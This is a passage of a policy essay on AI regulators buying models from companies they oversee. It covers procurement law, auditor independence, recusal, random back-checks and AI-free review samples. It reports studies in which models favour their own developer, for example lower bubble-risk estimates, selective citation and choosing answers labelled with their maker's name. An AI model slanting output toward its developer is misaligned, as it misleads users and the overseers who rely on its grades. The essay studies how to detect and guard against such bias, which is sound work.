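Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that the direction of the bias varies between models. They asked the same question several times, changing only the company's name. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, GPT models showed no difference, and Gemini was slightly more pessimistic when the company was Google.

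In another test, a user with an interesting job gets a better-paid but duller offer and asks for research on how much interesting work matters. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user was considering leaving Anthropic. This kind of slant is hard to notice because nothing is wrong with the papers on the list and the user doesn't know which ones are missing.

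In the test closest to a regulator's work, AI agents picked the best of four answers. One model had written all four, but each was randomly labelled with the name of a different model. On mathematical proofs, an agent running Claude chose the answer labelled as an older Claude model 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent favoured the GPT-4o label on one of the two sets of questions.

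The two studies had different results for OpenAI's models, which were biased in Finke and Casper's test but neutral in most of Betley and colleagues' tests. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tasks using Claude, so their results may make Claude look worse than its rivals. An oversight body can't infer much from a model's maker about how the model will behave on a particular task.

Neither study shows that a slanted answer changed a regulatory decision. The questions concerned news stories, investments and jobs, not incident reports with a fixed severity scale, and no official acted on the answers. A θ of 0.047 also can't be converted into a share of misgraded reports, so the one in twenty used for the invented regulator remains an assumption. I think this evidence justifies precautions that are easy to adopt, but not, on its own, rules that would deprive a regulator of its best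 tools.

### What US procurement law covers

US procurement law already deals with suppliers that have conflicting interests. Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule* traces the usual classification to a 1995 decision by the Government Accountability Office, which also hears complaints about contract awards. The decision distinguished three kinds of organizational conflict of interest:

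- Biased ground rules: a company helps set the requirements for a contract that it could then win.
- Impaired objectivity: a company has a reason to give the government something other than impartial advice.
- Unequal access to information: a company learns something through its government work that gives it an unfair advantage over competitors.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases, implies these categories without naming them. The government is rewriting the whole FAR, including Part 9, which covers these conflicts. The council in charge released interim text for Part 9 on 21 August 2025, according to *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025). It proposed formal rules for Part 9 and other parts on 18 September 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026).

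The interim text in *FAR Overhaul* requires the official handling a purchase to look for conflicts as early as possible and to avoid, neutralize or mitigate significant ones before awarding the contract. A company may not evaluate its own bid or a competitor's for the government without safeguards to ensure objectivity. If it sees other companies' confidential information while advising the government, it must agree with them to protect that information and use it only for that work.

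The text also limits how strict an agency can be by requiring the official to award the contract to the apparent winner unless a conflict of interest cannot be avoided or mitigated. Even then, the agency's head or a delegate can waive the rules in writing.

Congress ordered clearer definitions in 2022, and the council proposed them in January 2025. They were meant to go in Part 3, but the overhauled version left them out. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* reports that the council plans to issue a policy later.

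According to Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Wholesale Revamp of Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*, the 2025 proposal rejected the idea that a contractor's theoretical ability to act in bad faith is a conflict of interest. On that reasoning, a regulator worried about exposure could not have excluded a vendor merely because the vendor could read its questions. In the Austrian data protection case, by contrast, the risk of outside influence was a problem in itself. Procurement law exists partly to protect bidders from unfair exclusion, so it probably can't fully protect an overseer.

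### McKinsey and the FDA

The 2022 law followed an outcry over a consultancy that advised the FDA and drug companies at the same time, according to Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*. In April 2022, staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform reported that at least 22 consultants at the firm, McKinsey, had worked for both the FDA and opioid makers on related topics, some of them at the same time. McKinsey mentioned its FDA work when it pitched to Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, but did not tell the FDA about Purdue.

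McKinsey replied that it had advised the FDA on administration, not on particular drugs. In December 2024 it agreed to pay $650 million to settle federal investigations of its work for Purdue, including an allegation that it had failed to disclose the conflict to the FDA. The case against McKinsey rested mainly on this failure to disclose, not on proof that the conflict had changed an FDA decision about a drug.

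How an agency sorts its documents affects what it notices, though an AI vendor could easily argue, as McKinsey did of its own work, that summarising and sorting them is administrative. The FDA also relied on McKinsey to report its own conflicts, and a regulator that asks an AI vendor to do the same would repeat that mistake.

Bias toward a client is easier to test for in an AI model than in consultants. Researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times with only the client's name changed, which nobody could have done with McKinsey's staff.

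### Applying the three kinds to an AI contract

Impaired objectivity is the closest match. When the hypothetical regulator uses a developer's model to summarise and grade that developer's 600 reports, the developer has an interest in the results. The law fits imperfectly because it was written for contractors that give advice, and a vendor will say that it sells software. A regulator can avoid that argument by stating in the contract that the model's output counts as the vendor's work under conflict rules.

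Biased ground rules could arise when the regulator replaces its system. If staff ask the current model to draft the requirements for the next contract, the draft might require a feature that only the model's maker offers. Bias could also arise if staff use the model to compare bids. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported that in October 2026 no federal acquisition rule governed how agencies could use AI to evaluate bids. A regulator should keep a vendor's model out of any purchase that the vendor could bid on. It should be equally careful with the reporting rules and severity scale, which procurement law doesn't cover because they are not contracts.

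The other 9,400 reports raise the problem of unequal access to information, because those from competitors may describe unreleased products. The FAR's confidentiality agreements would give those competitors some protection, but they would protect the regulator less, because its main secret is which company it is investigating and why.

### Banning vendors or recusing models

The simplest rule would ban an oversight body from buying AI from any firm it oversees. This would prevent those firms from seeing the questions the body asks the AI or cutting off its access. A food inspectorate could still buy from any AI vendor, but a regulator of AI companies might be barred from buying from every leading one. The ban would have to cover resellers too, or the regulator could buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft. A US agency would probably need a statute to adopt the ban, because the Federal Acquisition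 Regulation (FAR) favours mitigating conflicts over excluding bidders. Congress can pass one, since agency-specific statutes override the FAR's general conflict rules.

Recusal is a milder rule, modelled on what judges do when they have a personal interest in a case. The body can still buy the model but can't use it on cases about its developer. The body can't rely on models to recuse themselves, so its own software has to route those cases away from the model. In Finke and Casper's test, only Claude models ever mentioned their maker as a reason for caution, and only sometimes.

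For the invented regulator, this means sending the developer's 600 reports to a second model. This would cost $450 a year at 75 cents per report, plus about $500 to test the second model on settled cases. If the second model has no slant towards this developer, the 30 mild grades a year disappear, and the developer no longer sees questions about its own reports. This is very good value, especially for a regulator that already has a standby vendor.

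The sender's name doesn't identify every relevant report. Suppose another 500 reports come from companies whose products run on the developer's model. A mild grade on any of these also helps the developer, and if one in twenty is graded mildly, there would be 25 such grades. The reporting form should ask which models were involved, and the software should route each report by the answer. The regulator also has to keep the recused reports out of the collection that the first model searches for similar incidents, or those searches will still return them.

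Cases about rivals are harder. A developer also gains when its model grades competitors harshly, and Finke and Casper's θ can't distinguish this from leniency toward the developer, because it measures only the gap between the two sets of grades. If a rival submits 400 reports and the model grades one in twenty too severely, that adds 20 errors. Extending recusal to rivals' reports seems logical, but if applied strictly it would amount to a ban on the model, because most of the companies that report to this regulator are the developer's rivals.

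The regulator can reasonably stop short of that, because companies will complain about unfairly harsh grades, which makes those errors easier to catch than lenient ones. It could keep using the model to read rivals' routine reports, but not when a penalty is likely or when staff are comparing companies.

Recusal doesn't work for cases about the whole industry, such as a study of whether AI agents are getting out of test environments more often and need stricter rules. Every developer would prefer the answer to be no, so switching to another developer's model doesn't remove the conflict of interest. For these cases, the regulator could use a publicly owned model, or use commercial models only to find passages and have staff write the conclusions.

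Hiding names is another simple safeguard. In Betley and colleagues' grading test, the preference disappeared when they told both agents to load only the questions and answers, without the labels. A milder request to load only what a fair assessment needed worked for Claude but not for OpenAI's agent. The regulator should therefore use software to remove company and product names before a model receives a report, rather than only asking the model to ignore them. A detailed description of an incident may still reveal which company was involved.

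### Keeping questions from the vendor's other staff

Even with recusal, the vendor still has access to thousands of the regulator's questions about other companies. A contract can require the vendor to prevent staff who work on sales, lobbying, litigation or product plans from reading them. Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules* lists such firewalls among the usual ways to mitigate a conflict, along with disclosure and selling off the conflicting business.

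The contract should also ban training on the regulator's data, set a short deadline for deleting logs, and give the regulator a record of everyone who opens them. Even so, the regulator would mostly have to trust the vendor, because the vendor would keep that record. Sending questions through a gateway shared by many agencies would make their number and timing less revealing, because the vendor would see only that some agency had asked.

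I would not rely on an information barrier for an open investigation of the vendor or its closest competitors. A barrier is probably good enough for ordinary incident reports, though it does not prevent slant in the AI's output.

### One-dollar offers

In August 2025, OpenAI offered US federal agencies a year of ChatGPT for one dollar per agency. Anthropic matched the price within days and extended its offer to Congress and the courts. Google and xAI soon charged less than 50 cents. Some of the agencies and courts that could accept these offers investigate AI companies or hear cases about them.

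A one-dollar deal would save the hypothetical regulator $7,499 a year, which is too little to buy its goodwill. The greater danger is that the regulator will come to depend on the product. By the time the normal price returns, staff will have learned how one model behaves and written their prompts for it, as FDA reviewers had before they lost access to Claude. The regulator may also never try rival products that are sold at a normal price.

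Agencies should be allowed to accept discounted AI from firms they oversee, since a poorly funded agency could use several such offers to compare models it otherwise couldn't afford. The rules should treat each offer as a trial with a fixed end date. The agency would have to budget for the normal price from the start and test at least one alternative before renewing. It would also have to pay full price or stop using the product while it had an open case against the vendor. The discount should be the same for every agency, so that the vendor can't reward a lenient one. Auditing has related rules, such as fee limits, rotation and cooling-off periods.

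### What vendors disclose about themselves

All these rules require information from vendors, such as whose model a product runs on and who can read the logs. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how well vendors answer questions like these on the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that a coalition of US state and local governments created for their AI vendors. More than 300 public bodies have used the form.

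The researchers interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from government, and analysed 39 completed forms. Officials wanted the forms to help them assess risks, but vendors often treated them as marketing or as a low-risk formality. The answers often lacked details buyers would need about design, testing and governance. Vendors had reasons to say little, including legal risk and the chance that competitors would read the published forms. The coalition mainly checked that the forms were complete, not that they were accurate.

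Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are useful for starting a conversation, as long as interactive or independent checks follow. Their sample was small, and the vendors were mostly small companies selling to local governments. A large AI developer might therefore behave differently, though it would have the same reasons to be vague and more to lose.

An oversight body already knows which firms it oversees, so it can check a vendor's name, owners and major investors against that list without asking the vendor. For facts only the vendor knows, such as which AI model its product uses, the contract should require a specific answer and prompt notice of any change, and set a penalty for false statements. Letting vendors answer the regulator privately would also remove one of their reasons to be vague.

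### Whether a ban leaves a good model to use

The main objection to a ban on buying AI from overseen firms is that a regulator of AI companies would have no good model left to buy. This is largely true. If the regulator used a much weaker model to avoid a slant that may affect 30 reports a year, it could easily miss more violations than the slant would have caused it to miss.

But a ban on buying could still allow regulators to download open-weight models, the best of which are only months behind the frontier. The difficulty is the cost of running one, which for the hypothetical regulator would be about 15% of its spending on reviewers if it ran the model alone, or 3% if it shared a service with nine other bodies.

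Downloaded models would still need to be recused from reports about their developers. In Finke and Casper's test, DeepSeek's downloadable models showed the second-largest partiality, and OpenAI's open-weight model was at least as partial as its commercial ones. Recusal is easy on a server that runs models from two developers, because each model can handle the reports about the other's developer.

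A total ban therefore seems too expensive for a small regulator acting alone, and perhaps unnecessary. The regulator could keep using commercial models for routine reports, with recusal rules and names removed, and ban them only from investigations and industry-wide studies. Those involve far fewer documents, so rented or shared computers would be enough. Any ban also needs an exception for testing, since a regulator of AI companies has to buy or otherwise get access to their models to examine them.

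## What auditor independence rules can and cannot supply

Companies choose and pay the accounting firms that audit them, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing a customer. Legislators have worked on this problem for decades, and several of their rules would suit a regulator that buys AI from a firm it oversees. The rules about money mostly don't apply, because the regulator pays the firm rather than being paid by it.

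### What the law requires

In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to adopt stricter rules for auditors. The new rules date from January 2003, according to FindLaw, and are now part of Rule 2-01 in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. The European Union's rules for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers are in Regulation 537/2014.

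| Rule | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Other work for the client | Bans ten kinds, including bookkeeping, legal services and designing financial software | Bans a similar list, and caps fees for permitted work at 70% of the average audit fee |
| Changing the partner in charge | After five years, with five years away | After seven years, with three years away |
| Changing the audit firm | Not required | After 10 years, with four years away; countries may allow 20 years after a public tender, or 24 with joint auditors |
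| Cooling-off before a senior finance job at the client | One year | Two years for partners, under a separate directive |
| Dependence on one client | No set percentage | Extra checks if a client pays over 15% of the firm's fees for three years, then at most two more years |

Accountants' ethics codes describe the threats behind these rules as self-interest, self-review and familiarity. Self-interest is the wish to keep a client's fees or get a job with the client. Self-review is checking one's own work, as when a firm audits figures from software it designed. Familiarity is trusting people too much after years of working with them. The bans on other work address self-interest and self-review, rotation addresses familiarity, and cooling-off periods keep an auditor from being lenient with a future employer.

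Rule 2-01 also has a general test, under which an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not be impartial. Nobody has to prove that the auditor favoured the client. This test is much closer to the ruling on Austria's data protection commission than to US procurement law.

### Turning the rules into rules for AI

The ban on self-review applies well to oversight bodies that use AI. An auditor may not prepare a company's accounts and then audit them, and by the same logic, a model that helped write an incident report should not grade it. Suppose companies draft 3,000 of their 10,000 reports with the same commercial model that the invented regulator uses for grading. If the model leaves out an important detail when drafting, it may well miss the omission when grading. Recusing the model only from reports about its developer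 would leave most of the problem in place, since most of the 3,000 reports come from other companies.

The reporting form would therefore need to record which model drafted the report, as well as which models were involved in the incident. Sending the 3,000 reports to a different model would cost $2,250 a year and would reduce shared error but not eliminate it.

The EU regulation also has rules for the public authorities that supervise auditors, and these rules are closer to a regulator's situation. Such an authority may consult practising auditors as experts but may not let them take part in its decisions. Nobody can join its governing body within three years of working for an audit firm, and practising auditors can't be inspectors.

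A model from an overseen firm resembles one of these outside experts. Under an equivalent rule, the model could find passages and summarise reports, but reviewers would have to set the severity grade themselves. The invented regulator would have to stop asking the model to propose grades, or at least hide its proposals until a reviewer had chosen a grade. This rule is workable, but it would slow reviewers down, and a slanted summary could still influence the grade.

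Cooling-off rules work for people. An official who chooses or configures the regulator's AI should wait a year before taking a job with the vendor. The EU's three-year rule for people moving in the other direction would be harder to copy, because many of the experts a regulator of AI companies needs already work for those companies. A cooling-off period wouldn't work for a model, because the model would keep whatever preferences its training gave it and would be obsolete after three years unused.

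### Why rotation runs out

A regulator could copy audit firm rotation by changing its vendor every few years. If a vendor can serve for at most T years and must then stay away for G years, the regulator needs at least 1 + G/T vendors, rounded up. The EU's audit limits, a ten-year term and a four-year gap, require only two. But ten years is a long time in a market where ChatGPT is only four years old. With a four-year gap, the regulator would need three vendors if the term were two years and five if it were one year.

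About three companies make the strongest commercial models, and a regulator of AI companies oversees all of them. Rotating between them would only replace one conflict of interest with another, and within six years all three would have had access to the regulator's questions. A food inspectorate could rotate vendors more safely but has much less need to.

Independence rules can limit a large company's choice of auditor. In *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026), the SEC's Kurt Hohl recounts an audit committee's complaint that the rules left it with no choice. Large multinationals need one of the few firms that operate worldwide, and some of those firms have conflicts of interest.

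It is also unclear what familiarity would mean for a model, since it doesn't form personal relationships with people at the companies it reads about. The regulator's staff, though, can become too trusting of a model that has usually been right and stop checking it. Upgrading the model doesn't necessarily help, because a new version from the same vendor leaves the business relationship in place, as a new partner from the same audit firm would.

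### When the regulator is the customer

An audit firm that gets 15% of its income from one client has a strong reason to keep that client happy. The hypothetical regulator gets no income from its vendor and pays $7,500 a year for the model, about 0.25% of what it spends on reviewers. A limit on financial dependence would never apply, even though all 10,000 reports pass through the vendor's model.

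Limiting the share of work that any one overseen firm's model does would make more sense. For example, the regulator could cap that share at half of its reports and require a tested substitute for the rest. This would do little about slant in the model's output, but it would reduce the disruption if a vendor cut off access and limit what any one vendor could see.

The ban on contingent fees, which depend on an audit's result, is easy to copy. A vendor's price and service should not depend on what the regulator finds about the vendor. But a vendor that could face a large fine or a delayed product launch will care far more about those findings than about a $7,500 contract. Paying the vendor more, or paying it through a third party, would not change that.

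### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that independence rules change behaviour comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must have a private auditor measure their pollution each year and report it to the state regulator. The plants used to choose and pay these auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

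Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
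- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring better auditors.

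Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants in the new system compared with the others, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

Because the experiment introduced all the changes at once, it can't show how much each contributed. It also tested people who took physical measurements, which someone else could repeat. The severity of an AI incident is more a matter of judgement, and a second reviewer may disagree for good reasons.

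Central payment does not help a regulator that already pays for its own AI, and an accuracy bonus on a $7,500 contract would be too small to matter to the vendor. Random assignment and back-checks are more useful. The regulator could assign each report at random to one of three models instead of rotating vendors every few years, leaving out any model whose developer has an interest in the report. No company would know which model would read its report, and each vendor would see only about a third of the reports. The regulator would pay for the same number of readings, but it would have to test and maintain three models.

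As a back-check, the regulator could have people regrade 120 of the 600 reports (20%) from its main vendor's developer, without seeing the first grades. This would take one reviewer about half a year at the usual speed. If one grade in twenty is too lenient, the sample should contain about six such grades. Six would be suspicious if an equally large sample from other companies contained only one or two.

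### Rotation and credit ratings

The evidence for rotation is weaker. Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) quotes Hatfield, who co-wrote a study that found that familiarity grows over time but found no significant benefit from changing the firm rather than the individual auditor. Hatfield estimates that a new partner needs two to three years to get up to speed, and a new firm may need a year longer. The law professor Steven Bainbridge replies that changing the partner leaves in place the audit firm's relationship with its client, along with the other services the firm sells.

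Later studies give each side some support. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* that auditors in China demanded corrections to companies' accounts before publication more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner presumably took more care because a successor would soon see the files. Italian companies have long had to change audit firms every nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* that the quality of these companies' accounts was lower in the first three years after a change than later.

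An oversight body can get some of the benefit found in China without changing vendors. Once a year, it could have a different model regrade all 10,000 of the previous year's reports for $7,500, and ask staff to examine the reports where the two grades differ most. The reviewers who approve the original grades might take more care if they know about this check, though it won't affect how the original model grades.

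Credit ratings show what can happen without such rules. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s the borrowers have paid them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how banks took advantage of this before the 2008 financial crisis by going to another agency when one refused their mortgage securities the top rating. Investors relied on the ratings, which collapsed with the housing market.

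The crisis had several causes, so it doesn't prove that payment distorted the ratings. Clearer evidence comes from the 1970s, when Moody's began charging borrowers a few years before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged borrowers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

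In 2010 the US Senate voted for a public board that would choose the rating agency for each security, a remedy much like Gujarat's. The final law only told the SEC to study the idea and then act on it, and the SEC never created the board. Payment reform can evidently work and still fail politically, because the firms that pay usually like to choose who checks them.

Rules also need enforcement. *Auditor Independence* (2024) notes that in 2021 the SEC charged Ernst & Young, one of the four biggest audit firms, and one current and two former partners with breaking independence rules. The client's chief accounting officer was allegedly involved too.

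### New laws for auditors of AI companies

Several US states are now writing similar rules for private bodies that check AI companies. Most of the proposals concern independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are licensed to check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. According to Kalkar and colleagues, California has passed one half of such a system and Illinois the other.

California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply to a state agency for designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods", and they need the designation by 2028 if they want to act as IVOs. But the law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028.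 The auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but the law doesn't name an agency to approve them.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would combine the two. The Commerce Department would license IVOs, and the largest developers would undergo an assessment every six months. Connecticut has begun a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs.

None of this settles how an auditor can be financially independent of a company that pays it. Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund, which would work as follows:

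1. A law requires AI companies to pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much checking they need.
2. A fund administrator, which neither the companies nor the IVOs help govern, collects the money.
3. Qualified IVOs submit plans for each evaluation, and a committee with fixed terms and recusal rules picks one. If several are suitable, it can rotate among them or choose competitively.
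4. The company may object to an IVO that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it may not choose its own.
5. The fund pays as the IVO completes agreed stages, whatever the result.
6. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators can veto.

This proposal includes most of what worked in Gujarat. The reserve could pay for back-checks, and a separate oversight body would inspect some evaluations at random. Kalkar and colleagues also want to ban IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, much as Sarbanes-Oxley bans auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The main difference is that a committee would choose the evaluator, whereas Gujarat used a lottery. A committee can choose an evaluator with the right expertise for the task, but companies can lobby it.

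The fund would not solve the familiarity problem, because few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models and many of them move in the same professional and social circles as the developers' staff. Most of the institutions in the plan also don't exist yet. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation and may benefit from such a fund, but the evidence from Gujarat supports their main argument about payment.

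### The White House accord

The largest developers will have outside auditors well before the Illinois requirement takes effect. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight. They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards for safety controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

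Under the accord, each company will hire its own auditor, which is the arrangement that failed for credit ratings. The accord is also weaker than the law on financial audits because it isn't legally binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. If the White House does so, it could also require a central body to assign and pay the auditors.

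Control over publication is another weak point. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* summarises a Reuters report from October that both companies had sought a say in what outside evaluators publish. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. A company can legitimately protect its trade secrets, but an auditor that needs the company's permission to publish bad news is not independent.

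The companies may also struggle to find auditors without conflicts. Anthropic has business alliances with the accounting firms Deloitte and PwC, and The Dig's *An auditor independence preview and several other silly SEC and DOJ proposals* argues that such deals leave Anthropic very few firms to audit even its accounts. Anthropic also partnered with the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Rule 2-01 doesn't cover safety audits, but if it did, this joint business would probably disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic.

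### Who checks the checkers' AI

Hardly any of these rules deal with the AI that auditors use. Rule 2-01 generally forbids an auditor to have a business relationship with a client, except when the auditor is "a consumer in the ordinary course of business". A firm that audits Anthropic could therefore apparently buy Claude at the normal price and use it on the audit. The SEC could still object under the rule's general test of impartiality, but nothing in the text requires the firm to use another model.

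The exception made sense for ordinary purchases from a client, such as office chairs, which have no effect on the audit. But a model that reads contracts and picks out suspicious payments does affect the audit. The EU regulation has a similar gap, because its list of banned services covers what an auditor sells to a client but not what it buys from one.

Newer rules have not filled the gap. In 2024 the US audit oversight board updated its standards on technology-assisted analysis, but the changes do not specifically address AI or how a firm should judge whether its tools are appropriate (Federal Register, 2024). The SEC is now reviewing its independence rules, partly because of AI, but it will not propose any changes before 2027, according to the CAQ's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026).

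The same is true of the plans for IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues would regulate evaluators' shareholdings, qualifications, methods and security in detail, but they propose no rule about whose AI an evaluator may use. An IVO could meet all their conditions and still test an OpenAI model with another OpenAI model, which might make the same mistakes. If it used a commercial service, it could also reveal its test plan to the company before the test began.

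California could fix this without a new law. Its agency has to decide what counts as "documented methods" under SB 813, and the agency could require each IVO to list the models it uses, who developed them and who can see the IVO's questions. The agency could also bar an IVO from relying on a developer's model to judge that developer, except when that model is being tested. The SEC could make a similar change by limiting the consumer exception to products that play no part in the auditor's conclusions.

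## Review tracks in which staff use no AI

Conflict-of-interest and independence rules determine whose AI an oversight body may use, and on which cases. A body can also set up an AI-free track, a set of cases that staff decide without any AI assistance. It can choose the cases in three ways:

- Random sample: software picks cases by lot, and the body compares the results with its AI-assisted work.
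- Review on request: a party affected by a decision can insist that people make it without AI.
- Reserved decisions: staff never use AI for certain kinds of decision, such as whether to fine a company.

Of these tracks, only a random sample measures how AI changes the body's decisions. Parties who ask for AI-free review probably differ from those who don't, and reserved decisions have no AI-assisted equivalent to compare them with. But reserving a decision prevents exposure, because the vendor never receives a question about it. The invented regulator could start by reserving the work for which it would already bar commercial models, such as investigations of its vendors and industry-wide studies, and then add decisions on penalties.

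### Why approving AI output is a weaker check

In most oversight bodies that use AI, a person approves or corrects the output. This review is a weak check if automation bias leads that person to follow the AI's bad advice or overlook what it missed.

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These results suggest that expertise offers only partial protection, but because the AI was simulated, they can't predict how often a real product would mislead a radiologist.

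A real tool produced a much better result in a court task. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt claims against defendants who had not responded. Some had an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each legal requirement and quoted the relevant passages. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the unaided students and 26% faster. They followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but caught most of the AI's mistakes.

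The students could check a quoted date or amount in seconds, which probably helped. Quotations are less useful if nobody opens them, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict along with its reasoning or confidence, but not when they saw only the evidence it had found. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw the AI's advice reduced over-reliance. This supports hiding the proposed grade until the reviewer has chosen one.

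None of these measures helps with cases that nobody looks at. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) describes a hypothetical conference where AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of them. Based on those numbers alone, the AI could have found anywhere from 13% of the acceptable papers, if the other 800 were all acceptable, to 100%, if none were. To find out, experts have to read a random sample of the 800.

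Adding more models doesn't solve this problem. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study in which the combined reviews of eight models omitted 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had noted in conference papers. The human reviewers may have been wrong about some of these, but an oversight body would want to know about them.

### How a random sample works

For the invented regulator, the procedure would have five steps:

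1. Selection: as each incident report arrives, software decides at random whether it joins the sample. Reports that the model grades as harmless have the same chance as any others.
2. Sealing: the AI processes the report as usual, but the software hides the summary, the similar incidents and the proposed grade from the unaided reviewer. That reviewer's computer also blocks chatbots and AI summaries in web searches.
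3. Separate decision: the unaided reviewer records a grade and the reasons for it. A second reviewer grades the same report with AI, without knowing that it is in the sample, since that might prompt extra care.
4. Comparison: when the grades differ, a senior colleague reads the report and decides which is right, without knowing which reviewer used AI.
5. Action: the regulator corrects any wrong grades and looks for patterns. If the AI-assisted mistakes favour one company, it stops using the model on that company's reports. If they concern one type of incident, it rewrites the prompts or stops using AI for that type.

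The model still reads every report, so its vendor can't tell which ones are in the sample. The regulator should also have two people grade some of the same reports without AI, to learn how often reviewers disagree even when neither uses it.

### How many cases the regulator needs

Suppose staff working without AI would grade 60 of the main developer's 600 reports (10%) as serious. If the model's slant leads AI-assisted reviewers to grade 30 reports too mildly, and 18 of those should have been graded serious, they will grade only 42 (7%) as serious.

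To detect this drop by comparing two separate groups of reports, the regulator needs about this many in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of reports that reviewers flag without AI, and p₂ is the share they flag with it. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. n is about 1,350 for a fall from 10% to 7% and about 200 for a fall from 20% to 10%.

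Filling two groups of 1,350 would take four and a half years of this developer's reports. If the regulator split one year's 600 reports into two groups of 300, it would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the drop.

It can do much better by having the same reports graded with and without AI. Separate groups may differ by chance in how many serious incidents they contain, and the formula has to allow for that. When both reviewers grade the same reports, only their disagreements matter. If the AI-assisted reviewers miss those 18 serious reports and the grades otherwise match, the pairs differ on 3% of reports, always in the same direction. A sample of about 260 reports is then enough, because it would contain about eight such differences, and chance would rarely put all eight in the same direction.

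Real reviewers will disagree more than this. If the unaided reviewer alone flags 5% of reports and the AI-assisted reviewer alone flags 2%, the regulator needs about 610 pairs, slightly more than the developer submits in a year. The paired design therefore makes the test barely feasible for one developer.

Testing whether AI makes reviewers milder in general is easier, because the regulator can use all 10,000 reports. It could assign about 840 of them only to unaided staff and compare their flag rate with that of the other 9,160. This would detect the same fall from 10% to 7% without anyone grading a report twice.

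### The ICML trial

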